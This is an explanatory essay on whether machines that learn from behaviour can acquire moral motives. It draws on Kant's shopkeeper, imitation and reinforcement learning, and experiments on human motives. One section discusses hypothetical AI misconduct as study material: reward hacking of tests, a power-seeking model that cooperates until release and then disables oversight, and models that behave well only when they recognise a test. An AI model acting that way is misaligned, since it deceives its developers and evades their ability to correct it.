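# Learning moral motives from behaviour: what imitation can and cannot capture

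## Motives, behaviour and learning by example

A motive is the consideration that moves an agent to act. One person returns a lost wallet because it belongs to someone else, and another returns it in the hope of a reward. An observer who sees only the returned wallet may be unable to tell which motive the person had. Philosophers have long discussed this difference between conduct and motive, mostly because it bears on praise and blame. It is now an engineering problem too, since developers build machines that learn how to act from records of human behaviour. It is an open question whether a machine that learns from good conduct can also learn the motive behind it.

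### Kant's shopkeeper

The standard example comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A merchant charges everyone the same price, so a child pays no more than an experienced buyer. He may do this because it is wrong to cheat people, or because a shop that overcharges soon loses customers, and his sales records would be the same in either case.

Kant says the merchant acts from self-interest alone, because fair prices are good business in a busy market. He bases this verdict on what he tells the reader about the man and his market. He claims only that the fair prices themselves are not enough to show that the merchant acted from honesty. Someone who had only the merchant's sales records could not tell whether his motive was honesty or self-interest.

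Kant's terms for the difference are still in use. A person acts in conformity with duty when she does what is right, for whatever reason, and from duty when she does it because it is right. Even a kind act may only conform to duty. Kant describes a man who helps others because their happiness delights him, and says that this help deserves praise but has no moral worth. If the man then loses his sympathy through grief and still helps because he ought to, his action has moral worth for the first time. Many readers find this too severe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* reports their objection that we do not think less of help given out of love for a friend. It also gives a reply from Kant's defenders that a good person may have all the warm feelings she likes, provided that the thought of duty would be reason enough for her to act.

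A maxim is Kant's word for the principle on which a person acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every maxim has three parts: a type of act (A), the type of circumstance in which the person means to do it (C), and the end she hopes to achieve by it (E). The shopkeeper's sales book records the act, charging the usual price, and the circumstance, a customer who does not know the going rate. It does not record the end, which might be keeping the customer's trade or simply dealing honestly.

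### How a machine learns from behaviour

Much machine learning starts from records that, like the sales book, pair situations with actions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines *imitation learning* as learning in which an expert supplies data about its own behaviour and a learner tries to reproduce that behaviour. The expert may be a person or another program. In the simplest case, the data are demonstrations, each of which records a situation and the action the expert took in it. The learner uses them to work out a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities of several actions. In the sales book, the situation would be a customer asking for a pound of sugar, and the action would be the price.

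The most direct method is behavioural cloning. Engineers train a model to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation, then let it act on its predictions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, presents this as ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to match inputs to correct outputs. Each example contains little information. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis illustrate this with a vehicle at a crossroads, where the learner receives the label "turn right" but not how strongly the expert favoured right over left. Likewise, a clone of the shopkeeper would receive the price he charged, but not whether he had been tempted to ask for more.

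*Reinforcement learning* needs no demonstrations. The learner tries things out, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more of it. The rule that assigns the scores is the reward function. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains that the human expert judges the learner's performance in reinforcement learning but performs the task in imitation learning. Researchers also use reward functions to represent what an agent values. A profit-minded shopkeeper might be represented by a function that counts coins, and an honest one by a function that deducts heavily for every customer cheated.

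Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a move from asking how an expert acts to asking why. This helps because a learner that has the goal can still pursue it after circumstances change, when copying the old actions might fail. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar advantage in a related method, which learns a reward function from users' feedback and then trains a policy on it. Because the goal and the behaviour are learned separately, people who understand the reward function know what the agent is optimising for.

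Inverse reinforcement learning does not necessarily find motives. A function that rewards long-run profit and one that rewards honesty can both rank the same fixed price highest, in which case sales records are not enough to distinguish them. A reward function also differs from a motive in the ordinary sense, because it summarises what a pattern of choices favours, whether or not a matching consideration actually moved the agent.

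### How developers train a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers usually train it in stages.

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which developers repeatedly adjust the model to better predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining produces a "base model" with broad knowledge, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that it does not ensure that the model will follow a user's instructions.

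Pretraining, viewed as imitation, is close to behavioural cloning, where the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. The demonstrators are all the people whose writing is in the training data, including honest people, swindlers, and novelists who invent characters of both kinds.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, each typically pairing a request with a good response. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as a continuation of the same predictive training on examples of the desired behaviour. On that account, it teaches the model little that is new and mainly draws out and shapes abilities the model already has. A developer who wants an honest assistant can include honest answers in these examples. The examples need not come from people, since developers also train models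 on the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own responses, and a person, a program or another model scores them. Some scores reflect which answers people prefer, while others come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the score depends only on the answer, an honest answer gets the same score whatever motive produced it.

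Unlike a sales book, text can include people's reasons for what they did, so a training example can contain the explanation along with the deed. Some developers now rely on this. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how they should behave and why. The accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, argues that models need to understand the reasons to use good judgement in novel situations. It adds that Claude itself uses the document to generate training data, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses.

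In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that they want "genuine care and ethical motivation", as well as good conduct. They want Claude to avoid clearly unethical actions because it has internalised good values, not merely because Anthropic approves of avoiding them. This is very nearly Kant's distinction, used as a training goal. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to the document.

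### Why the motive matters in practice

When honesty is also profitable, a shopkeeper who charges fairly because it is right behaves the same as one who does so for the sake of his trade, and their customers have little reason to care about the difference. But if a traveller stops by who does not know the local prices, will never return and has nobody in town to complain to, only the first shopkeeper still has his reason to charge fairly.

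Kant observed that breaking with a maxim of prudence can sometimes be very advantageous, and he called lawful conduct without a moral ground "contingent and precarious". Knowing an agent's motive helps predict what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances, whether or not one accepts the rest of Kant's philosophy or cares about the motive's moral worth.

Engineers describe a situation unlike those in training as *out of distribution*, and language models meet such situations constantly once the public starts using them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, applies the shopkeeper's problem to these models. Suppose a model in training exploits flaws in its tests to get high scores. It may be reward-seeking, choosing actions because it believes the grader will reward them. It may have only a bundle of narrower habits that happened to score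 well, such as writing code that fits the known test cases. Or it may want power later and be cooperating until its developers release it. All three would behave alike in training. The essay argues that after release, the power-seeking model might try to disable the systems that oversee it, a capable reward-seeker might look for inventive ways to get its reward, and the model with only habits would be unlikely to carry out any very novel plan.

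Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers the same families of motives. Its argument is theoretical and identifies motives that training could favour, but does not measure how common they are in existing models. The essay also acknowledges leaving out a possibly dominant influence, the effect of a model's own reflection on its motives. Still, its central claim is modest and hard to dispute. If several motives lead to the same behaviour in training, good behaviour in training cannot rule out the bad ones.

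Askell and Carlsmith give a less dramatic example, in which a model is trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not help the person. The advice sounds caring, but they worry that the model could generalise from it to being the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to, and that this trait would cause harm in other situations.

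Testing a system in more situations before release helps, but the system's motives can affect the results. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being graded will pass every test it recognises as a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

### Three questions about learned motives

Asking whether imitation can capture a moral motive involves three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

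*Do the data reveal the motive?* The question is whether an ideal reader, with the complete sales book and unlimited time, could tell from this evidence which kind of shopkeeper kept it. Kant doubted that anyone can be certain an action was done from duty, and the mathematics of inferring reward functions gives more precise reasons for caution. Much depends on what the record contains, because a year in which honesty nearly ruined the business is better evidence of motive than ten good years.

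*Does training on the data produce the motive in the model?* This question is about causes, and its answer can differ from the answer to the question about evidence. The ruinous year might convince any human reader that the shopkeeper was honest, while a model trained on the same pages learned only to quote the usual price. Conversely, a record that fits several motives may still push a model towards one of them, because pretraining has already made the model more likely to continue the pattern in some ways than in others.

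Some evidence suggests that examples can instil more than the responses they contain. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models on reactions voiced by an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, then tested them without that role, using either a standard assistant prompt or none at all. The trained belief persisted in all 30 combinations of model and setting, although the shift was only 44 to 88 per cent as large as in the original setting. This result concerns beliefs rather than motives, but it weakens the assumption that training on behaviour can only produce a copy of that behaviour.

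*Would the result count as a moral motive?* Suppose a model refuses to overcharge even when cheating would pay and no one could find out, and researchers trace the refusal to something inside it that represents honesty. Kant held that only a rational being can act on the thought of the law itself, so his followers will ask whether the model has a will that such a thought could determine. People who accept sympathy as a moral motive will ask whether the model can care about anyone. An engineer who wanted only reliable honesty may have no further questions.

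## Kant on why no action is certainly done from duty

Kant set a strict standard for moral worth and doubted that anyone could be sure an action met it. He gives his reasons at the start of the second section of the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (Academy edition, 4:406–409). The passage concerns what people can learn from experience about why they and others act, so it bears directly on whether a record of good conduct can reveal the motive behind it.

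### What the passage argues

Kant accepts as fair the complaint that people who study human conduct cannot cite one certain example of someone acting from pure duty. Many actions agree with duty, but we can always doubt whether the agent did them because they were duties. Some philosophers have therefore attributed all human action to more or less refined self-love. Kant notes that these philosophers still accepted morality itself, but thought that people who were noble enough to recognise a worthy ideal were too weak to live by it.

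Kant thinks the shopkeeper cannot be certain, even by looking inward, that he charged a fair price from duty. Suppose a woman has made a great sacrifice to do what was right, and after examining herself as keenly as she can, she finds no motive except duty that could have been strong enough to move her. Kant says that even she cannot safely conclude that duty did move her, because the real cause may have been a hidden impulse of self-love, with the thought of duty as a pretence. People like to credit themselves with noble motives, and even the most strenuous self-examination never fully uncovers what he calls "the covert incentives".

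Kant has already argued that an action from duty gets its moral worth from the maxim on which the person acts, not from the result she hopes for. An observer could confirm every fact about the result and still know nothing about the maxim. Kant concludes that we can never establish from experience, with complete certainty, even one case in which a person's maxim rested solely on moral grounds.

Kant limits this claim with the words "complete certainty" and "solely", so he is not saying that nobody has ever acted from duty. He says that a cool observer, especially an older and shrewder one, will sometimes doubt whether true virtue exists anywhere in the world. He grants, out of love for humanity, that most of what people do conforms to duty, but adds that a closer look keeps revealing "the dear self".

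Kant is quite confident that the shopkeeper acts from self-interest, so he does not treat all motives as equally hard to identify. Halper (2023), in *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue*, argues that Kant is consistent about this difference throughout his work. Halper finds that whenever Kant denies that people can know their motives, he is denying that they can know they acted from genuine moral principles, and he never denies that they can know they failed to. A merchant who overcharges a child can be sure that he did not act from duty, because the act is contrary to duty. He may still deceive himself about this, but no limit on human knowledge prevents him from knowing it.

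### Duty, examples and imitation

Kant infers that the concept of duty does not come from experience, because experience contains no certain case of acting from duty. A sceptic might infer instead that duty is a fiction, but Kant holds that what reason requires does not depend on whether anyone has ever done it. In his example, everyone owes their friends complete honesty, even though there may never have been a completely honest friend.

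Kant also has an argument that does not depend on doubts about motives. He thinks a moral law holds necessarily and for every rational being. People can learn from experience only how human beings happen to be, so experience could not justify such a law, even for someone who could read minds. Anyone who thinks, as David Hume did, that morality serves the needs of human social life will reject this view of moral law, but can still accept Kant's point that motives are hard to observe.

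Kant then tells people who hope to learn morality from good examples that "in morality there is no imitation," because they need a standard for judging who is good before they can choose a model. He says we must compare even Jesus with an ideal of moral perfection before we can recognise him as holy. An apprentice who copied everything his master did would learn to charge fair prices, but also to pay the carter late. To copy only the fair pricing, he would need some idea of which habit was right.

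This argument is about what makes a moral judgement correct, and it still leaves room for examples in moral education. Kant says they encourage people by showing that what the law commands can be done and by making a general rule vivid. In a footnote a few pages later, he observes that when people are shown an honest deed, done under great temptation and without seeking any advantage, they wish they could act the same way. He adds that even fairly young children feel this, and that mixing in any other incentive weakens the effect.

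There is some tension here, since an example can prove that acting from duty is possible only if people know that the action really was done from duty, and Kant has just said they cannot know this for certain. The footnote avoids the problem because it concerns an action as someone describes it, and a storyteller can state the motive. A record of real conduct cannot establish the motive with the same certainty. Kant's remark on imitation therefore implies that a learner could not tell from examples alone which of them deserved to be followed, or why, but it does not rule out acquiring a moral motive through examples.

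### The man who lost his sympathy

The philanthropist who goes on helping after grief has taken his sympathy is a more informative case than the shopkeeper, because his circumstances change. While he was cheerful, sympathy and duty would have led him to the same acts, and nobody watching could have told which of them moved him. If he still helps once the sympathy is gone, something else must be enough to make him help. Kant also removes the inclination in his example of the duty to stay alive. Nearly everyone takes care to stay alive and wants to do so. But a man in hopeless grief who longs for death and preserves his life because it is his duty acts on a maxim with moral content.

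Such a change would be weaker evidence about a real person than it seems in the story. After losing his sympathy, the grieving man might help out of habit or because his neighbours expect it, rather than from duty. Kant rules this out by stating that the man acts without any inclination, but an observer could not know that. Nor could an observer be certain from the change what moved the man before. He may have acted from duty all along, or grief may have made him take duty seriously for the first time.

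People have long complained that Kant is too severe on warm feelings. Friedrich Schiller joked about this in a passage that Simmons (1989) quotes at the start of *Kant on Moral Worth*. A worried man confesses, "Gladly I serve my friends, but alas I do it with pleasure", and is advised to try despising them so that he can do his duty with aversion.

### When several motives would each be enough

Schiller's joke depends on what Kant thinks about actions with more than one motive, which Kant hardly discusses. Richard Henson (1979), in *What Kant might have said*, argued that Kant did not notice the problem. An action is overdetermined when respect for duty and some other motive are both at work and either might have been enough. For example, a shopkeeper may think cheating is wrong, but he may also like his customers and want to keep their trade.

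Nicol (2000), in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis*, describes Henson's distinction between two things Kant might have meant by moral worth. On the "fitness-report" model, an action has moral worth if respect for duty was present and would have been enough by itself, whatever other motives the person had. On the "battle-citation" model, an action has moral worth only if the person acted from duty alone, when their inclinations were opposed or indifferent. Henson found the second model in the *Groundwork*, mainly because of the grieving philanthropist, and the first in Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals*.

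Henson also answered Schiller's joke, as Banham (2011) explains in *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth*. The joke works only if Kant believes both that inclination cancels an action's moral worth and that doing one's duty without moral worth is a fault. Henson thought the *Groundwork* committed Kant only to the first belief. People can honour someone for winning a hard battle without wishing such battles on anybody.

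Barbara Herman replied in 1981 that Henson had misunderstood what was wrong with inclination. Pomona College's *What is the Motive of Duty?* (2023), a set of course notes on her article, goes through her cases. The shopkeeper would cheat if he could get away with it. A sympathetic person who sees someone struggling with a heavy box will want to help, even if the box is full of art stolen from a museum. When either of them does the right thing, it is partly luck. Herman concludes that a moral motive must give the agent an interest in whether the action is right. On her reading, the philanthropist's grief matters because he now helps out of that interest and no longer depends on his mood to do so, not because his earlier cheerfulness did any moral harm.

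Herman also found a difficulty in the idea of a motive that "would have been enough". If this means enough to overcome any inclination that could have opposed it, the test measures a person's general strength of character, which Banham's *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011) describes as confusing moral worth with virtue. An honest act today should not lose its worth because the same person would have given way under a much greater temptation. Herman prefers to ask which motive the person acted on. As Nicol explains, she relies on Kant's distinction between an incentive, a consideration that attracts the agent, and a motive, an incentive the agent has adopted as her reason. A shopkeeper can feel the pull of friendship and profit and still charge a fair price only because it is fair.

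Duty can also work in the background, as what Herman calls a limiting condition. The course notes compare it to thrift. A wish to save money does not make anyone want a car, but it can rule out an extravagant one. Similarly, a person may act from ordinary motives while being ready to stop if what she wants to do turns out to be wrong.

Nicol objects that this does not resolve the hardest case, that of people who adopt two reasons at once. Herman denies moral worth to any action whose maxim includes a non-moral motive, so a greedy shopkeeper who forces himself to be fair earns moral worth, while one who is fair from both duty and kindness does not. Ferguson reports a more basic doubt in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*. Noa Latham argues that it makes no sense to say that a person has several motives for an action but only one moves her.

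These views require an observer to find out different things. On the fitness-report model, the observer must find out what a person would do without her other motives, and her conduct in situations where they are absent is good evidence. Herman's question is harder to answer from outside. If the shopkeeper is honest with a passing stranger whom he could safely cheat, that suggests he would be honest in town even if it were unprofitable, but it does not show whether he was thinking of honesty or of his trade on an ordinary day there.

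### How far weaker evidence can go

Hardly any belief about the world is completely certain, and people judge each other's motives every day without such certainty. Kant himself allows a weaker standard than certainty in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where he discusses a man who has resolved to become better and wants to know whether the change is real. Kant's answer, which Ware (2009) examines in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, is that if the man's conduct improves steadily for long enough, he may infer that his character has improved, "but only by way of conjecture". Ware points out that a long run of good deeds does not show how the man would act in a harder situation, and that Kant never says how long is long enough. Kant also proposes comparing the man's whole life before and after the change, which Ware thinks is better because a sharp contrast can be informative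 even after a short time.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to see how much such conjectures are worth. Take an observer who thinks it equally likely that the shopkeeper is moved by duty or by concern for his reputation. In its simplest form the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if duty moves him ÷ probability of the evidence if reputation moves him)

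Suppose the observer watches a thousand ordinary sales, all of them honest. Both motives make an honest sale equally likely when customers can compare prices, so no sale changes the odds between them. The odds are still even after a thousand sales, and they would stay even after any number of further sales of this kind.

Suppose the observer learns of a sale that the shopkeeper believed nobody could check, and that the probability of his being honest in such a sale is 0.95 if duty moves him and 0.30 if reputation does. One honest sale multiplies the odds of duty by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, which raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.76. After three such honest sales, the odds are about 32 to 1 and the probability is about 0.97, which a thousand routine sales could not achieve.

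A dishonest sale is strong evidence against duty. Under these assumptions, its probability is 0.05 if duty moves the shopkeeper and 0.70 if reputation does, so it divides the odds in favour of duty by 14. If he cheated the fourth stranger after dealing honestly with three, the probability of duty would fall from 0.97 to about 0.69.

These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the sales are independent given the motive. If the shopkeeper suspected that all three strangers were inspectors, the three sales together would be little better evidence than one, and even one would be poor evidence. Someone must also find out about a sale that the seller thinks is secret, which is why psychologists take care to arrange such situations in the laboratory.

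A more serious problem is that the observer has considered only two motives. Kant's remarks on self-flattery suggest a third. The shopkeeper may want to think of himself as honest, and he may enjoy that thought as much when alone as when watched. Suppose this pride makes him honest in an unchecked sale with probability 0.95, the same as duty, and the observer starts by thinking all three motives equally likely. The table compares the results.

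| Honest sales nobody could check | Duty, if the only alternative is reputation | Duty, if pride is also possible | Pride | Reputation, if pride is also possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The sales almost rule out reputation as the motive, but the probability of duty never rises above one half. Duty and pride would lead to the same acts, so the sales don't change the odds between them. An observer who began by thinking duty nine times as likely as pride would end up giving duty a probability of 0.90, but her confidence in duty over pride would come from what she already believed about people.

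The two motives might be told apart in situations where a man has an excuse to cheat and still feel honest, such as an ambiguous weight on the scales. A man who mainly wants to feel honest may cheat more often in those situations than a man moved by duty would, so his behaviour there gives some evidence of his motive. But an observer can always imagine a further motive that would lead to the same behaviour as duty in the new situation too. For example, a shopkeeper's honesty may be overdetermined, with duty and concern for his reputation each enough to keep him honest. He would then be just as honest with strangers as a shopkeeper moved by duty alone. Sales that nobody checks can show that his honesty doesn't depend on his reputation, which is enough for most practical purposes, but they can't establish that duty was his only motive, as Kant requires when he says "solely".

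### Motives hidden from the agent

This calculation shows a limit on what an observer can learn from acts. The shopkeeper might still know his own motive and could settle the matter by telling the truth about it. Kant makes the stronger claim that the shopkeeper may not know his motive either.

Ware separates two reasons for this. One is self-deception. People want to think well of themselves, so they judge the purity of their own motives poorly. His example is Oscar Wilde's Dorian Gray, who spares a girl from scandal and feels sure that he has reformed, until he sees the stains on his portrait and concludes that he acted from vanity and curiosity. Bayes' rule can accommodate this problem by treating a sincere report as weak evidence. If a man moved by duty would sincerely report that motive with probability 0.95, and a man moved by hidden self-love would do so with probability 0.90, then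 the report raises the probability that he acted from duty from 0.5 to only about 0.51.

The other reason is that, for Kant, introspection cannot reach the ground on which a person adopts her maxims. Halper connects this with Kant's theory of freedom. To act from duty is to let a principle of pure reason determine what one does in the world of experience, and Kant says no theory can explain how such a cause has its effects. If he is right, nobody could ever collect confirmed cases of action from duty and use them to check a figure such as 0.95. A reader who does not share Kant's metaphysics can set this reason aside, but the problem of self-deception remains.

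Some scholars think that the stronger doctrine cannot be Kant's. Berg (2020) argues in *Kant on moral self opacity* that to act from duty is to act while conscious that the moral law is determining one's will. An agent who could never know this could not act from duty at all, so the doctrine would make the idea of acting from duty unintelligible. Halper replies with a line from the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant says that the agent himself cannot see how much pure moral content his disposition contained in any deed. Halper also thinks that Berg conflates two kinds of awareness. A person can have the moral law clearly in mind while she acts, and even feel respect for it, without knowing that this is why she acted.

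Halper has the stronger argument in this exchange, and the distinction does not depend on Kant's metaphysics. A shopkeeper may sincerely think "it would be wrong to cheat her" as he names a fair price. He cannot tell just by noticing this thought whether he would have named the same price without it, because that is a question about cause and effect. Someone who can change his circumstances and watch what he does may be better placed to answer it than he is.

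## How experiments tell people's motives apart

Psychologists and economists have been changing people's circumstances to tell their motives apart since at least the early 1980s. They list several motives that could each explain the same act, find a situation where those motives would lead to different acts, and put people in it. In the Bayes calculation, this means replacing a sale that is equally likely under both motives with a sale that is much more likely under one than the other.

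Experiments on motives usually assign people at random to different versions of a situation. Shopkeepers who often serve passing strangers may differ in temperament from those who serve only neighbours, so comparing their sales books would confuse the effect of the customers with differences between the shopkeepers. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average, so the experimenter can attribute a difference in their conduct to the situation.

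### Concern for the sufferer or for oneself

People who feel sympathy for someone in distress are more likely to help. They may want the other person to be better off, or they may want to end their own discomfort at watching someone suffer. The social psychologist Daniel Batson realised that these two motives should lead to different behaviour when a person can walk away instead of helping.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes one of his team's experiments, published in 1981. Students watched what they took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while she did a task. The broadcast was actually a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. She was clearly uncomfortable and explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student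 whether they would take Elaine's place.

Batson's team varied how much sympathy students felt for Elaine and how easily they could escape. They influenced sympathy by giving each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very like the student's own or very different. They varied the ease of escape by telling some students that they would have to watch eight more rounds if they refused, and telling others that they could leave. The table gives the predictions for students who felt strong sympathy.

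| What sympathy produces | Helping when it is easy to leave | Helping when it is hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| A wish that Elaine should suffer less | High | High |
| Only a wish to end one's own distress | Low | High |

The results fitted the first row. Students with strong sympathy were willing to take the shocks even when they could leave, and Batson's team found the same pattern when they varied escape in a different way and used another kind of need. In another experiment, they told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", the highest of four levels. Helping then followed the second row, even among students who reported a good deal of sympathy. These students may still have cared about the sufferer but cared more about avoiding severe pain. An observer who had seen only this experiment might have concluded that they didn't care about her at all.

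Critics objected that leaving the room might not end the distress. A student who felt strongly for Elaine might expect to keep thinking about her, and so would have a selfish reason to help. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to put the sufferer out of their minds. Sympathy was still associated with more helping when people expected this to be easy. In 1997, Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection, that people help because they feel a kind of oneness with the sufferer. The researchers measured this feeling partly with pictures of overlapping circles. Batson's team replied with two experiments that corrected what they saw as flaws in the method, and again found that sympathy affected helping.

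Sympathetic people might also help because they fear being judged if they refuse. In 1986, Batson's group gave students notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet and invited them to spend time with her. The researchers asked some students to imagine Janet's feelings as they read and others to read objectively. They also led some students to believe that nobody would know if they refused, and others to believe that both Janet and the experimenter would know. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more help than those who had read objectively, whether or not they believed anyone would know about a refusal.

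This result has not held up well. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, considered the original samples too small and ran a preregistered replication with a large one. Volunteering did not differ by whether people expected others to know, but it was also not significantly higher among those who had imagined Janet's feelings. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports a similar null result when people shared real money. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2018 study of 680 online participants that clearly supported the link between empathy and helping, and McCauley and colleagues did find that people who reported more concern helped more.

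The failed replication weakens Batson's case, although it does not directly affect the experiments with Elaine, which raised sympathy by other means. His method depends on increasing sympathy without changing anything else. If asking people to imagine another person's feelings doesn't reliably change how much they help, researchers who use that instruction have to rely on how much concern people report. People who report more concern may also differ in other ways, such as caring more about seeing themselves as kind.

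### Choosing not to know

A person who wants others to do well has a reason to find out how her choices affect them, while someone who only wants to avoid seeming unfair may prefer not to know. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) used this difference in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* to study generosity in the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much money she and a passive recipient get.

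Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, describes a plain version of the experiment in which option A gave the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B gave them $5 each. Seventy-four per cent of the dictators chose B, giving up $1 so that a stranger could have $4 more.

Other dictators played a version in which they still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but the recipient's payoffs might be swapped, which would make A better for both players. The two arrangements were equally likely, and dictators could click a button to find out which applied, for free. 44 per cent did not click. Of these, 86 per cent chose A, accepting an even chance that the recipient would get only $1. Among dictators who clicked and learned that A would hurt the recipient, 25 per cent chose it.

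Dana and colleagues concluded that many people had been fair in the plain version mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. A shopkeeper with this motive might charge honest prices for years but never test scales he suspected of weighing in his favour.

Other researchers have repeatedly found the same behaviour. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, reported in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original paper with the same main title. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 per cent) avoided the information. But the rate varied between studies from 16 to 73 per cent, and some experiments in Norway and in settings involving donations or trust found no effect.

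It is harder to say why people don't click. Spiekermann notes that some may sincerely think fairness demands a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. Their preference for fairness would be real, but the norm they follow wouldn't cover cases where they are uncertain. Others may not be paying attention. Grossman and Hua report that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose between knowing and not knowing, and fewer still when the game showed them the payoffs unless they declined. But inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because people readily clicked when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse for a selfish choice. A few people avoid the information to stay generous, since they might be tempted if they knew what generosity would cost.

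### Guilt and fairness in a trust game

The dictators in the two versions were different people, so the experiment cannot show which of the fair-minded 74 per cent would have avoided the button. To learn about one person's motive, a researcher has to watch that person in several situations. Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019) did this with a trust game in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*.

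In the ordinary game, an investor has ten tokens and sends some of them to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, here by four, and the trustee decides how much to give back. Trustees commonly return about half. A trustee might do this out of inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, or guilt aversion, a dislike of letting down an investor who expected half.

The researchers separated the two by giving the trustee information that the investor did not have. The investor always believed that the multiplier was four. The trustee knew that it was really two in a quarter of the rounds and six in another quarter. The table shows what a trustee acting on each motive would do when the investor has sent all ten tokens and therefore expects 20 back.

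| Motive | Multiplier 2 (trustee holds 20) | Multiplier 4 (trustee holds 40) | Multiplier 6 (trustee holds 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt aversion | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Inequity aversion | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Moral opportunism | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Greed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers call a strategy moral opportunism if the player always follows one of the two moral rules but chooses whichever lets them keep more tokens. An opportunist splits the tokens equally when there are few of them and meets the investor's expectations when there are many.

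To classify their 57 participants, van Baar and colleagues fitted a formula for the trustee's utility to each person's choices:

U = Θ × payoff − (1 − Θ) × min(guilt + Φ, inequity − Φ)

Payoff is the share of the multiplied tokens that the trustee keeps. Guilt grows with the square of the gap between what the investor expects and what the trustee returns, and inequity grows with the square of the distance from an equal split. Θ is the weight the trustee gives to her own payoff. If Φ is well below zero, the smaller of the two bracketed terms tends to be guilt, and the formula describes a guilt-averse person. If Φ is well above zero, the formula describes an inequity-averse person. When Φ is near zero, the trustee uses whichever standard costs her less, as an opportunist does.

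The researchers classified 24 people as inequity-averse, 21 as opportunists, 7 as greedy and 5 as guilt-averse. They found nearly the same proportions when they repeated the experiment with 102 people. The formula also predicted choices they had left out when fitting it, accounting on average for 86 per cent of the variation. They point out that nobody could estimate the formula from the ordinary trust game, because three of the four motives lead people to return the same amount in that game.

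The motives might still have been a product of this particular game. When the multiplier is two, an honest trustee who wants to meet expectations must hand over every token, and that pressure could turn guilt-averse people into opportunists. To test this, van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues (2020, *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*) had people play again with multipliers of four, six and eight. Only 2.1 per cent of the opportunists became guilt-averse. Varying the investor's beliefs while keeping the real multiplier fixed may have made guilt aversion somewhat more common, but inequity aversion and opportunism remained the most common motives. Participants' own accounts mostly agreed with the classification. For instance, inequity-averse people gave more weight to a fifty-fifty split than any other group did.

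Of the four lines of research, this one provides the best evidence that an experimenter can infer a person's motive from behaviour, but the labels cover more than one motive. A trustee who always returns what the investor expects may hate to disappoint people, or may only want the investor to think she is fair. Either motive would lead her to return 20 tokens in every column of the table. Someone who always divides the tokens equally may dislike unequal outcomes, or may believe she owes the investor half.

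### Signs of motive in the brain

Two motives that lead to the same act might still produce different brain activity. In *The brain's functional network architecture reveals human motives*, Hein, Morishima and colleagues (2016) activated either empathy with the recipient or reciprocity (the wish to return a kindness) in participants before they made generous choices. The researchers could predict with high accuracy which motive lay behind the same altruistic act from how activity in one brain region influenced activity in another, but not from the level of activity in those regions.

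According to a statement by the University of Zurich, selfish participants made more altruistic choices only after the researchers activated empathy, while participants who were already generous did so only after the researchers activated reciprocity.

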